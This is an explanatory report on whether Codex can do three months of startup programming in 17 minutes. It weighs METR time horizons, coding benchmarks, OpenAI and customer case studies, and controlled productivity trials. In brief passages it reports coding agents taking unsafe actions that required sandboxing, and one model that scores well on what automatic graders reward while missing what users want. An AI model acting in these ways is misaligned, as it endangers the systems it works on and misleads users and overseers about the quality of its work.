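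The time horizon measures the size of a task in human hours, though it is often mistaken for the time a model spends working. A model may finish a 27-hour task in one hour or in ten, depending on how fast it writes and how long the tests take. Altman's 17 minutes is a run time, so it can't be compared directly with METR's figure. For his claim to hold, an agent would need a horizon of about 520 hours and would also have to finish the work in 17 minutes.

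A 50% success rate is also lower than most founders would want. They can rerun the agent after a failure, but only if they notice the failure, and there are some tasks that a model fails every time.

### The latest figures

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

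In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Growing from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is slightly slower than METR's figure, but the two agree fairly well given that the tasks have changed since then.

At 80% success the horizons are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, gives 4 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Benjamin Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year and judged in October that this was on track (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which has published much on how soon AI might match people.

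Long horizons are hard to measure because few people have time to do long tasks for a test. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. In reply to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a METR staff member agreed that there were too few long tasks and that this model's true horizon was beyond what the tasks could accurately measure. The longer tasks in the November update should help.

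The human times are uncertain as well. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data without that assumption. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically fast or slow by as much as individuals differ from one another. Counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, a possible bias that remains untested.

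Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR had acknowledged in its original paper. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or judgment. The model doesn't have to deal with other agents, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. A rise from one hour to 27 on tasks of this kind is still a large change in what a programmer can hand over, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the measure shows almost nothing of substance. But a startup's work differs from METR's tasks in all of these ways.

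METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which test to build is more like deciding which product to build than solving a programming exercise is.

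### From 27 hours to 520

A YC batch is about 19 times as long as a 27-hour task, which is 4.3 doublings. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models would reach 520 hours after about 15 months, in early 2028. This is only an illustration, and changing one assumption at a time moves the date considerably:

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Months from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
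| 27 hours now, 520 needed, doubling every 3.6 months | 4.3 | 15 |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times longer | 3.1 | 11 |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 5.5 | 20 |
| The work is two founders' 1,560 hours | 5.9 | 21 |
| The agent must succeed 80% of the time, starting from 6 hours | 6.4 | 23 |
| Horizons double every 196 days | 4.3 | 27 |

The last row uses the slower trend from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which covers models back to GPT-2 in 2019. Even with that trend, the date falls in early 2029. Because growth is exponential, fairly large errors in the starting point shift the date by only a few months.

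A more serious risk is that the trend won't continue. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that recent progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train a model by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. A three-month project contains more of that work than a three-day task. For example, somebody has to decide what to leave out, and may learn only weeks later whether the decision was right.

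The trend could also speed up, because AI now helps develop its successors. According to Naam, METR estimates that Anthropic's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and thinks AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. If they are right, the pace depends partly on how long companies can keep increasing their spending.

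### Shorter horizons at work

At OpenAI, agents succeed on much shorter tasks than METR's figures suggest. The company found that its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

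These percentages allow a rough estimate of the 50% horizon using METR's curve. If the typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, the horizon rose from about 54 minutes in March to 2.4 hours in the autumn. It therefore doubled roughly every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the autumn figure is only about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

Much of that difference may come from how the two organisations estimate human time. METR's times are for skilled programmers who may not know the field, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's researchers know their systems well, so a job they finish in three hours might take one of METR's testers several days. A startup falls somewhere between these two cases. Its founders have no old code to learn at first, which makes METR's figure more applicable, but within weeks they know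 their program better than any newcomer would.

Naam is more pessimistic because he looks at 80% success. By that standard, he finds a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's data implied. The rough estimate above fits this, with an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 17 in the autumn, so OpenAI's agents got much better at long jobs while still failing at many short ones. The match with Altman's 17 minutes is a coincidence, because the horizon measures how long a task takes a human, while Altman was describing how long Codex worked.

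OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different work as the models improved. If that work was harder, the success rate understates the progress. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, avoids this problem by giving six models the same real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Rebuilding a program that already exists

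The best evidence that agents can do months of programming comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR. An agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, and its version must produce exactly the same output as the original. Some of the tests that check this stay hidden until the end. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the 25 programs include tools for compression, cryptography and biological data. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest would take a human engineer weeks to months without AI.

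Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that an engineer would need two to 17 weeks. That range includes 13 weeks, the length of a YC batch, so an agent may already have done three months of one person's programming in a single run.

At 40 hours a week, the engineer would work 80 to 680 hours, which makes the agent between 6 and 49 times as fast. For Altman's claim to hold, the agent would have to be about 1,835 times as fast, and 17 minutes is only 2% of the time the gotree run took. Even if the whole run went 4.5 times as fast, the gain OpenAI advertises for its Ultrafast mode, it would take more than three hours. The largest jobs take far longer. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

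When the test came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) relays an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could have rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool.

The agents may have had some help from memory, because the original programs are open source and the models probably saw the code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had memorised, so memory can't explain all the successes. For the official ranking, agents also write each program in two languages, generally Go and the much less common Ada, and Epoch AI runs every task three times.

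An existing program is an unusually good specification. If it is unclear what a command should do with an empty file, the right answer is whatever the original does. The tests compare the results automatically, so the agent can fix mismatches for hours without asking anyone and can check whether it has finished. In the same reply about long tasks, METR's staff member acknowledged that MirrorCode had turned out to be less representative of the tasks in METR's main set.

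A startup has no existing program to copy, so it has to work out what to build. The developers of gotree had already decided which 40 commands biologists needed, and the two to 17 weeks don't include that work. A founder who wants to make software for dental practices, for example, has to find out whether dentists would rather have help with appointments or with insurance claims. The first answer may be wrong, and an agent could then build the wrong product even if it made no programming mistakes. MirrorCode supports the idea that agents can do very large programming tasks once somebody has decided what the program should do.

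### Code that somebody else would accept

Code can pass every test and still cause trouble for the next person who changes it. In June 2026 the software company Cognition, which makes its own coding agent, released FrontierCode, a benchmark that checks for this problem. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, argue that correct code is now the minimum, and that the question is whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, would merge the agent's pull request.

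In Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent gets a copy of a real open-source project and one reported problem, and works alone on a fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works. Graders also use criteria written by maintainers to judge whether the change breaks anything else, whether the code is clean, and whether it follows the project's conventions.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in a comparison that Anthropic published in November. The same model passed 83.5% of the tests in Vals AI's trial of whole web applications. The tasks are too different to compare the scores directly, but an application that mostly works for its users may still contain a lot of code that a maintainer would not accept.

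OpenAI included FrontierCode 2.0 in its launch charts for GPT-6.2. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's best scores on most of those charts were similar to Anthropic's, at a much lower price. If that holds for FrontierCode, Codex's current models also score around half. But thezvi finds Astra very good at whatever an automatic grader rewards and bad at working out what the user wanted, a weakness that would matter more to a founder than to someone running a benchmark.

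A new startup can tolerate untidy code for a while, since it has no maintainer to satisfy and may throw the first version away. Untidy code becomes a problem later in the batch, when the founders change the product every week in response to users. Each change then builds on code they didn't write and may not understand, and they can lose a customer if a fix breaks something else.

### Who has expected too much

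Past forecasts are a reason not to dismiss Altman's claim too quickly. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated it most, while AI experts came closer but still expected too little.

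Forecasters did especially badly on programming and mathematics. Todd had predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast. AI scored 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one of these in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years.

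The leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would arrive in six months tended to take six to 18. Altman belongs to this group, but he was describing what Codex could already do, so the rule doesn't strictly apply. If his remark is treated as a forecast anyway, a delay of about a year would also roughly match METR's trend for when agents will reach 520-hour tasks. Neither the rule nor the trend covers whether agents could finish those tasks in 17 minutes.

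Todd found that most forecasters, including himself, had been about right on one subject. They had expected that AI would not have a large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it hasn't had one.

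## How long have real products built with Codex taken?

OpenAI's own engineers have taken weeks or months to build products with Codex. These projects are a generous test of Altman's claim, because the engineers know the tool better than almost anyone and OpenAI chose which projects to publicise. The team on the largest project estimated that it worked ten times as fast as it would have by hand, whereas Altman's claim implies a factor of about 1,835. Companies outside OpenAI have reported bigger time savings, but on narrower jobs.

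### A million lines in five months

In late August 2025, three OpenAI engineers began a new software product and decided to write none of its code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) described the result five months later. Codex had written about a million lines, including the tests, the documentation and the team's own tools. The team had grown to seven and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, some daily, and outsiders were testing an early version. *OpenAI Codex Day Keynote* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that an OpenAI speaker later said the product served millions of users, but the team's own, much lower figure is more credible.

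Lopopolo estimates that the work would have taken about ten times as long by hand, or about 50 months. At that rate, one person's three months of work would take 52 hours, a little over a working week and about 180 times as long as 17 minutes. At 40 hours a week, the original three engineers alone would have put in about 2,600 hours, compared with 1,560 for two hard-working founders in a YC batch.

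Codex has improved since then. The team at first merged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, and Vaughan reports that a newer model raised this to between five and ten. An interview for Tessl's *Harness Engineering* gives 70 per engineer per week, about four times the original rate if the engineers worked five days a week. (Tessl gives the starting rate as 3.5 a week, but OpenAI's post says 3.5 a day.) If the whole project had sped up as much, the factor would be 40 and three months of work would take 13 hours. That estimate is probably too low, since a team can merge four times as many pull requests without finishing its product four times sooner.

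### An Android app in 28 days

Sora was OpenAI's app for making videos from short written descriptions. After it came out on the iPhone, four engineers used Codex to build the Android version between 8 October and 5 November 2025. *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days* (Hum and Marsan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's staff had a working app after 18 days and the public had it ten days later. The Android version reached the top of Google's app store on its first day, but OpenAI has since closed Sora.

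At 40 hours a week, four engineers would work 640 hours over those four weeks, more than the 520 hours one person would work during a YC batch. Hum and Marsan write that an app of this scope and quality would typically take many engineers months, but they give no figure for calculating a speed-up.

The team had a head start that few startups have. The iPhone app and its servers already existed, so Codex could read how a feature worked there and write the Android equivalent. The engineers also didn't have to find out what users wanted, because iPhone users were already making videos in large numbers.

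The engineers also tried something close to what Altman described. They gave Codex a single short instruction to build the Android app from the iPhone code. The result technically worked, but it was unreliable and not good enough to use. They soon dropped this approach, designed the app's structure themselves, and built a few complete features for Codex to imitate. They estimate that Codex wrote 85% of the finished app. The single-instruction attempt was in autumn 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

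### What happened in six weeks

Another OpenAI project seems at first to have taken only six weeks. In November 2026 Brian Yang, an engineer at the company, gave a conference talk called "Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI". His team used Codex to build the product, the system that shows ads in ChatGPT, with no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026).

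The six weeks, however, measure how quickly the product earned money after launch. The abstract published by QCon San Francisco (2026) describes building the product with Codex "from day one" and then scaling it to more than $100 million in annual revenue in under six weeks. This matches Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026), which counts the six weeks from the start of the pilot. "Annualized" means that OpenAI was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, or about $8.3 million a month, not that it had already collected $100 million.

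How long ChatGPT's advertising took to build is less clear. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads hit 100m in six weeks* (2026) traces reports of advertising formats in development back to November 2025. Altman paused the work on 2 December so that OpenAI could focus on improving ChatGPT, and the company announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026. The first advertisements appeared on 9 February. The engineers had 24 days if they started after the announcement, or about three months if they started in November, though roughly half of that time fell in the pause.

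The first version also left out much of what advertisers expect. Digiday reported that in January OpenAI was still hiring engineers to build the basic systems. Even when OpenAI was testing a tool for buying ads, Digiday found that advertisers could not track whether an ad led to a sale or get advanced reports. OpenAI opened that tool to small and medium-sized businesses in May, according to its post *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*. So the product was earning money months before it had all its main parts, which is what YC tells its companies to aim for.

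The $100 million is weak evidence of how fast Codex works, because ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, and early advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 each to reach them. A startup with the same software would have had no users to show the advertisements to.

### Three months of work in two days

OpenAI has published a case that closely resembles Altman's comparison, except that the work took two days. In *Sierra completes 3 months of work in 2 days with Codex*, engineer Allen Chen describes a job at Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service. He had to add rules about who could see and do what in Pinecone, Sierra's internal AI platform. He estimated that this would have taken at least three months without Codex.

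Chen and Codex first drew up a plan with hundreds of steps. Once he had approved it, Codex divided the work among several agents, which wrote more than 100 pull requests containing 50,000 lines of code. He then had Codex test each change in a web browser and report what it had checked. The two days included the planning, the testing and the rollout of the new rules across the company. Chen had expected the work to take three months without Codex, or 65 working days, so he finished it about 33 times as fast.

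The software company Asana reported an even larger saving. Its engineers had expected to need at least five years to remove Enzyme, an outdated tool for testing code. According to OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026), up to four agents did it in two weeks, starting from a five-sentence prompt. An engineer checked on the agents twice a day and reviewed every change. OpenAI published the case on 18 August 2026, 15 days before Altman spoke in Chapel Hill, so it gives a good idea of what Codex could do at the time.

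| Project | Time with Codex | Estimated time without it | Speed-up factor | Three months of one person's work at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's million-line product | 5 months | about 50 months | 10 | 52 hours |
| Sierra's access rules | 2 days | at least 3 months | 33 | 16 hours |
| Asana's removal of Enzyme | 2 weeks | at least 5 years | 130 | 4 hours |
| Altman's claim | 17 minutes | 3 months | 1,835 | 17 minutes |

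Asana's project comes closer to the speedup Altman claimed if one counts labour instead of calendar time. The company had expected to spend about $6 million on staff. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, that pays for 20 years of one engineer's work, but Asana's engineers spent only a week and a half. By this rough calculation, Codex reduced the human labour by a factor of nearly 700, which is more than a third of the factor Altman's claim requires.

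But removing Enzyme is very different from starting a company. The engineers knew exactly what to remove, and they had to make the same kind of change repeatedly. Sierra's job was also well defined, although it affected the whole platform. Asana's technology chief, Amritansh Raghav, cautioned that not every project lasting years would shrink to weeks.

All the factors in the table depend on guesses about how long the work would have taken by hand, because nobody did it that way. An engineer who has just finished a job in two days may overestimate how long it would otherwise have taken. Three months at an established company also tend to include meetings and other duties, which would make work by hand look slower than it was. OpenAI uses the Sierra and Asana stories to sell Codex, so they probably show it at its best.

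### Where the time went

Lopopolo writes that progress on the million-line product was slower than expected at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure to work toward large goals. When Codex failed, the engineers worked out what was missing and had Codex build it. They tried putting all their instructions in one long file, but it went out of date and left Codex less room for the task. A file of about 100 lines that pointed to more detailed documents worked better. The engineers also had to write down what they had agreed in chats and meetings, because Codex could use only information it could read.

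The engineers who built the Android app spent time on planning. For any substantial change, they first asked Codex to read the relevant code and explain how it worked. They corrected its explanation and settled on a plan with it before it wrote any code. Hum and Marsan think the planning was worthwhile, because Codex could then work alone for longer and they could check the result against the plan.

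Once Codex was writing code quickly, the engineers couldn't keep up with it. They often had one session working on video playback, another on search and a third on error handling, and each returned something for them to approve. Hum and Marsan compare this to Brooks's law, the observation by computer architect Fred Brooks that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Each additional session, like each additional engineer, needs someone to direct it and combine its work with the rest.

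Testing was the bottleneck for Lopopolo's team, so the engineers let Codex start its own copy of the product, click through it in a browser and read its error logs. They also handed nearly all code review to other agents. By February 2026, Codex could take a single prompt, reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it, record the repaired version and merge the change. It called on a person only when a decision needed judgment. Lopopolo warns that other teams shouldn't expect this without a similar investment.

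Even when Codex worked alone, single tasks often took hours. Lopopolo's team regularly saw runs of more than six hours, often overnight. At an OpenAI event in December 2025, an engineer presented a run of about 12 hours. The engineer also described an earlier run in which Codex spent seven hours on a change of roughly 500 lines, going through more than 200 rounds of work on the tests. Current models are faster, but a difficult change still needs many rounds of testing.

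The engineers also had to clean up after Codex, which copied patterns from the existing code, including bad ones. For a while, Lopopolo's team spent every Friday doing this. The team then wrote down its rules and set agents to look for violations in the background and propose corrections. Most of these took a person less than a minute to review.

Yang met similar problems on the advertising system. InfoQ lists sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents among the failures he described. His team used several layers of tests and kept agents in sandboxes, closed-off environments where a mistake can do little damage. They reviewed pull requests in batches, which interrupts engineers less often but can delay finished changes. Yang advised other companies to adopt coding agents gradually.

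Products also need repairs after release. OpenAI has built a system in which Codex agents investigate slowdowns in ChatGPT and propose fixes for engineers to review. In just over three months, it handled more than 1,700 investigations and found the cause in over 600 of them. A startup with a few dozen users would have far fewer slowdowns to investigate, but its founders would have to deal with them alongside their other work.

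People may soon spend much less time checking code. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said in a podcast interview that AI already scans every pull request at OpenAI for security problems and blocks the ones it flags. He expects correctness and security checks to become automatic, according to 龙's Chinese report on the interview, *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. He thinks people should focus on what they are trying to do and whether it is worth doing.

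### Smaller products

A YC company's first version is usually much smaller than these products, so their build times don't rule out the modest reading of Altman's claim, that Codex can write such a version in about 17 minutes. The team behind the million-line product averaged about 9,200 lines per working day. At that rate, a 5,000-line web application would take about half a day, and a small application needs much less preparation and review.

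Sierra's Pinecone, before Chen added the access rules, is a closer comparison. Its developers mapped out much of the product in a couple of days and had a first working agent within a week. They saved time by connecting Pinecone to the software that runs Codex instead of writing their own, which Chen says can take entire teams months. Three months after Pinecone launched inside the company, more than 90% of Sierra's staff were using it. That is impressive, but the developers had an advantage over most founders because their first users were colleagues whose work they knew.

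Altman's example of the man who sold his software to 50 people would be an even better test, since those customers were willing to pay. But Altman didn't give Axios the man's name or any dates, so the story is only an anecdote, though a believable one.

A quickly built product can also reach the public before anyone has checked that it is safe. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and soon attracted wide attention. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails* reports that Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said he "did not write one line of code" for it. He used AI, though not necessarily Codex.

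Three days after the launch, researchers at the security company Wiz discovered that outsiders could read and change everything in Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the cause was a wrong database setting. The mistake exposed private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for the agents. Anyone with the tokens could have posted as any agent on the site. Some of the private messages contained keys to their senders' OpenAI accounts, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook.

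Moltbook's team closed the security hole within hours, with help from Wiz, although the researchers could still alter existing posts after the first fix. The episode took little of the team's time only because outside experts found the flaw, reported it privately and helped to fix it. Most founders can't count on that, so they need to allow time for someone to look for similar flaws before they charge strangers for a product built in minutes.

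## How much faster do developers work with AI in measured studies?

In a study from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when they could use AI. Most later studies show gains, often between 20% and 100%, and a few estimates are higher. None is close to the 1,835-fold speedup that Altman's remark implies for one person's work.

### The trial in which AI slowed people down

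The 19% figure comes from a randomised trial by METR, which makes it an obvious one to cite against Altman. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code.

The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. For every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. They defined the tasks before the toss, so AI couldn't improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. When they could use AI, they mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

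The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%. AI instead increased their time by 19%, but afterwards the programmers believed it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to distrust any claimed speed-up based on someone's impression, including Altman's 17 minutes.

The slowdown is weak evidence about Codex in late 2026. The best models of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour, compared with up to 27 hours now. The programmers knew their projects so well that an assistant had little to add, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that future models might well speed up the same people on the same projects.

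Weaker tools had also helped developers elsewhere. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three randomised experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers given an early assistant that only suggested the next piece of code completed 26% more tasks, although the margin of error puts the increase anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

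### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both results are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

The real gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI, so the study didn't measure those tenfold speed-ups. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

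*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second trial and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot. The programmer who gained most was 25% faster. So no group in the trial had enormous gains, but the trial couldn't measure gains for people and tasks that weren't included.

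METR then tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In another study from February, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its staff ran in January. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff had spent, depending on the person. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, a way of working that the randomised trials were poorly designed to measure.

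METR regards these factors as upper limits. The AI model's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and the staff used Claude Code only where they expected it to help. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall.

In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

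### A company that ordered twice the output

The best evidence of what coding agents do for a whole company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests per engineer. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

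AI was probably not responsible for all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. If management's order had made everyone submit 10% more pull requests, that 10% would cancel out. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Only about 12% came when a developer first used the tools, and the rest built up as they used them more.

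The company didn't decide at random who would use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. A developer might have started using AI in the same month that they changed their habits for another reason. Two alternative methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though they probably understate an effect that grows over time. The study also can't separate the effects of practice from those of better models, because Anthropic released three new models while use of the tools was rising steeply.

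The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise, which suggests that sudden failures didn't become more common. However, this measure wouldn't detect code that works but will be hard to change later.

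Code review became the bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. AI reviewers covered 84% by the end, up from about 19%. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than comparable ones written by people.

A startup might gain more from AI than this company did because all of its code is new. AI raised the company's output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones. Conditions at the company were otherwise already close to ideal, since it put no limit on what developers could spend on AI. The average monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer to $856 in nine months.

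Evidence from Microsoft also suggests that the gains last. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares engineers who started using Claude Code or a similar Microsoft tool in January 2026 with colleagues who didn't. It reports that in late April the adopters were still merging more pull requests than expected.

### From lines of code to downloads

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and measured their output at several stages. The increases below are the combined effect of three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

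| Stage | Output with AI, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately. People also tend to try new tools when they are busy, so their extra work could look like an effect of the tool. To check for this, they ran the same analysis on two products without AI. One had no lasting effect and the other raised commits by 23%, far less than the 109% increase for agents that work alongside a programmer.

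Developers who adopted Codex in 2025 made 94% more commits, not counting those Codex submitted by itself, but their releases rose by only 0.2%. Releases rose by 29% among those who adopted Claude Code. This doesn't show that Claude Code was the better tool, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Both tools have also improved a great deal since.

Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing with a model in which every stage needs both the output of the stage before it and some human effort. Somebody has to check the code, fit the pieces together and decide when the product is ready. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much while human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

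(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly a stage depends on the previous one, and *σ* measures how easily more output from the earlier stage can replace human effort. The data on code completion fit best with *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort.

By this formula, if AI sped up the writing of lines of code by Altman's factor of 1,835 and did nothing else, output at the next stage would rise by only 59%. After four more stages, the number of releases would rise by about 9%. Writing code infinitely fast would give almost the same result.

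Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylized. Today's agents do more than it assumes, including testing code, combining changes and opening pull requests, and the measured gains at those stages were already larger than the model predicted. The researchers expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over later stages. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises companies to look at where people spend too much of their time and see how AI can help there.

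The gains shrink again when software reaches the public. About 100,000 new iPhone apps appeared in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before mid-2025. But new apps on Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores were used no more in total during their first three months than the smaller groups of apps released earlier. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to find and try them.

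### Newer results, large and small

Some of the largest figures come from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The multiple was 2.5 at the end of 2025 and 5.8 in the following quarter, so it has probably risen further since.

METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how the eightfold increase affected research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped only with coding, a standard economic formula gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research per person. Kwa (2026) lowers this to about 2.5 because AI tends to write longer code for the same job and people now write code they barely need. Others at METR disagree with the estimate. It could also be too low, since AI helps with more than coding.

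OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) points out that this could mean 80% of the lines or some AI involvement in 80% of the work. Neither measures how much faster the engineers work. If that work had once taken 80% of their time and now took none, they would be five times as fast, but they still have to instruct the agents and check the results.

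*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports that over two days of trials, an AI agent didn't help industrial robotics developers complete more tasks, work faster or produce better solutions. Many of the developers had little experience with agents, and the quality of the code they produced with AI improved between the two days. The agent did worst on the tasks most like those it had handled well in earlier, tidier tests, which suggests that benchmark results may not carry over to real work.

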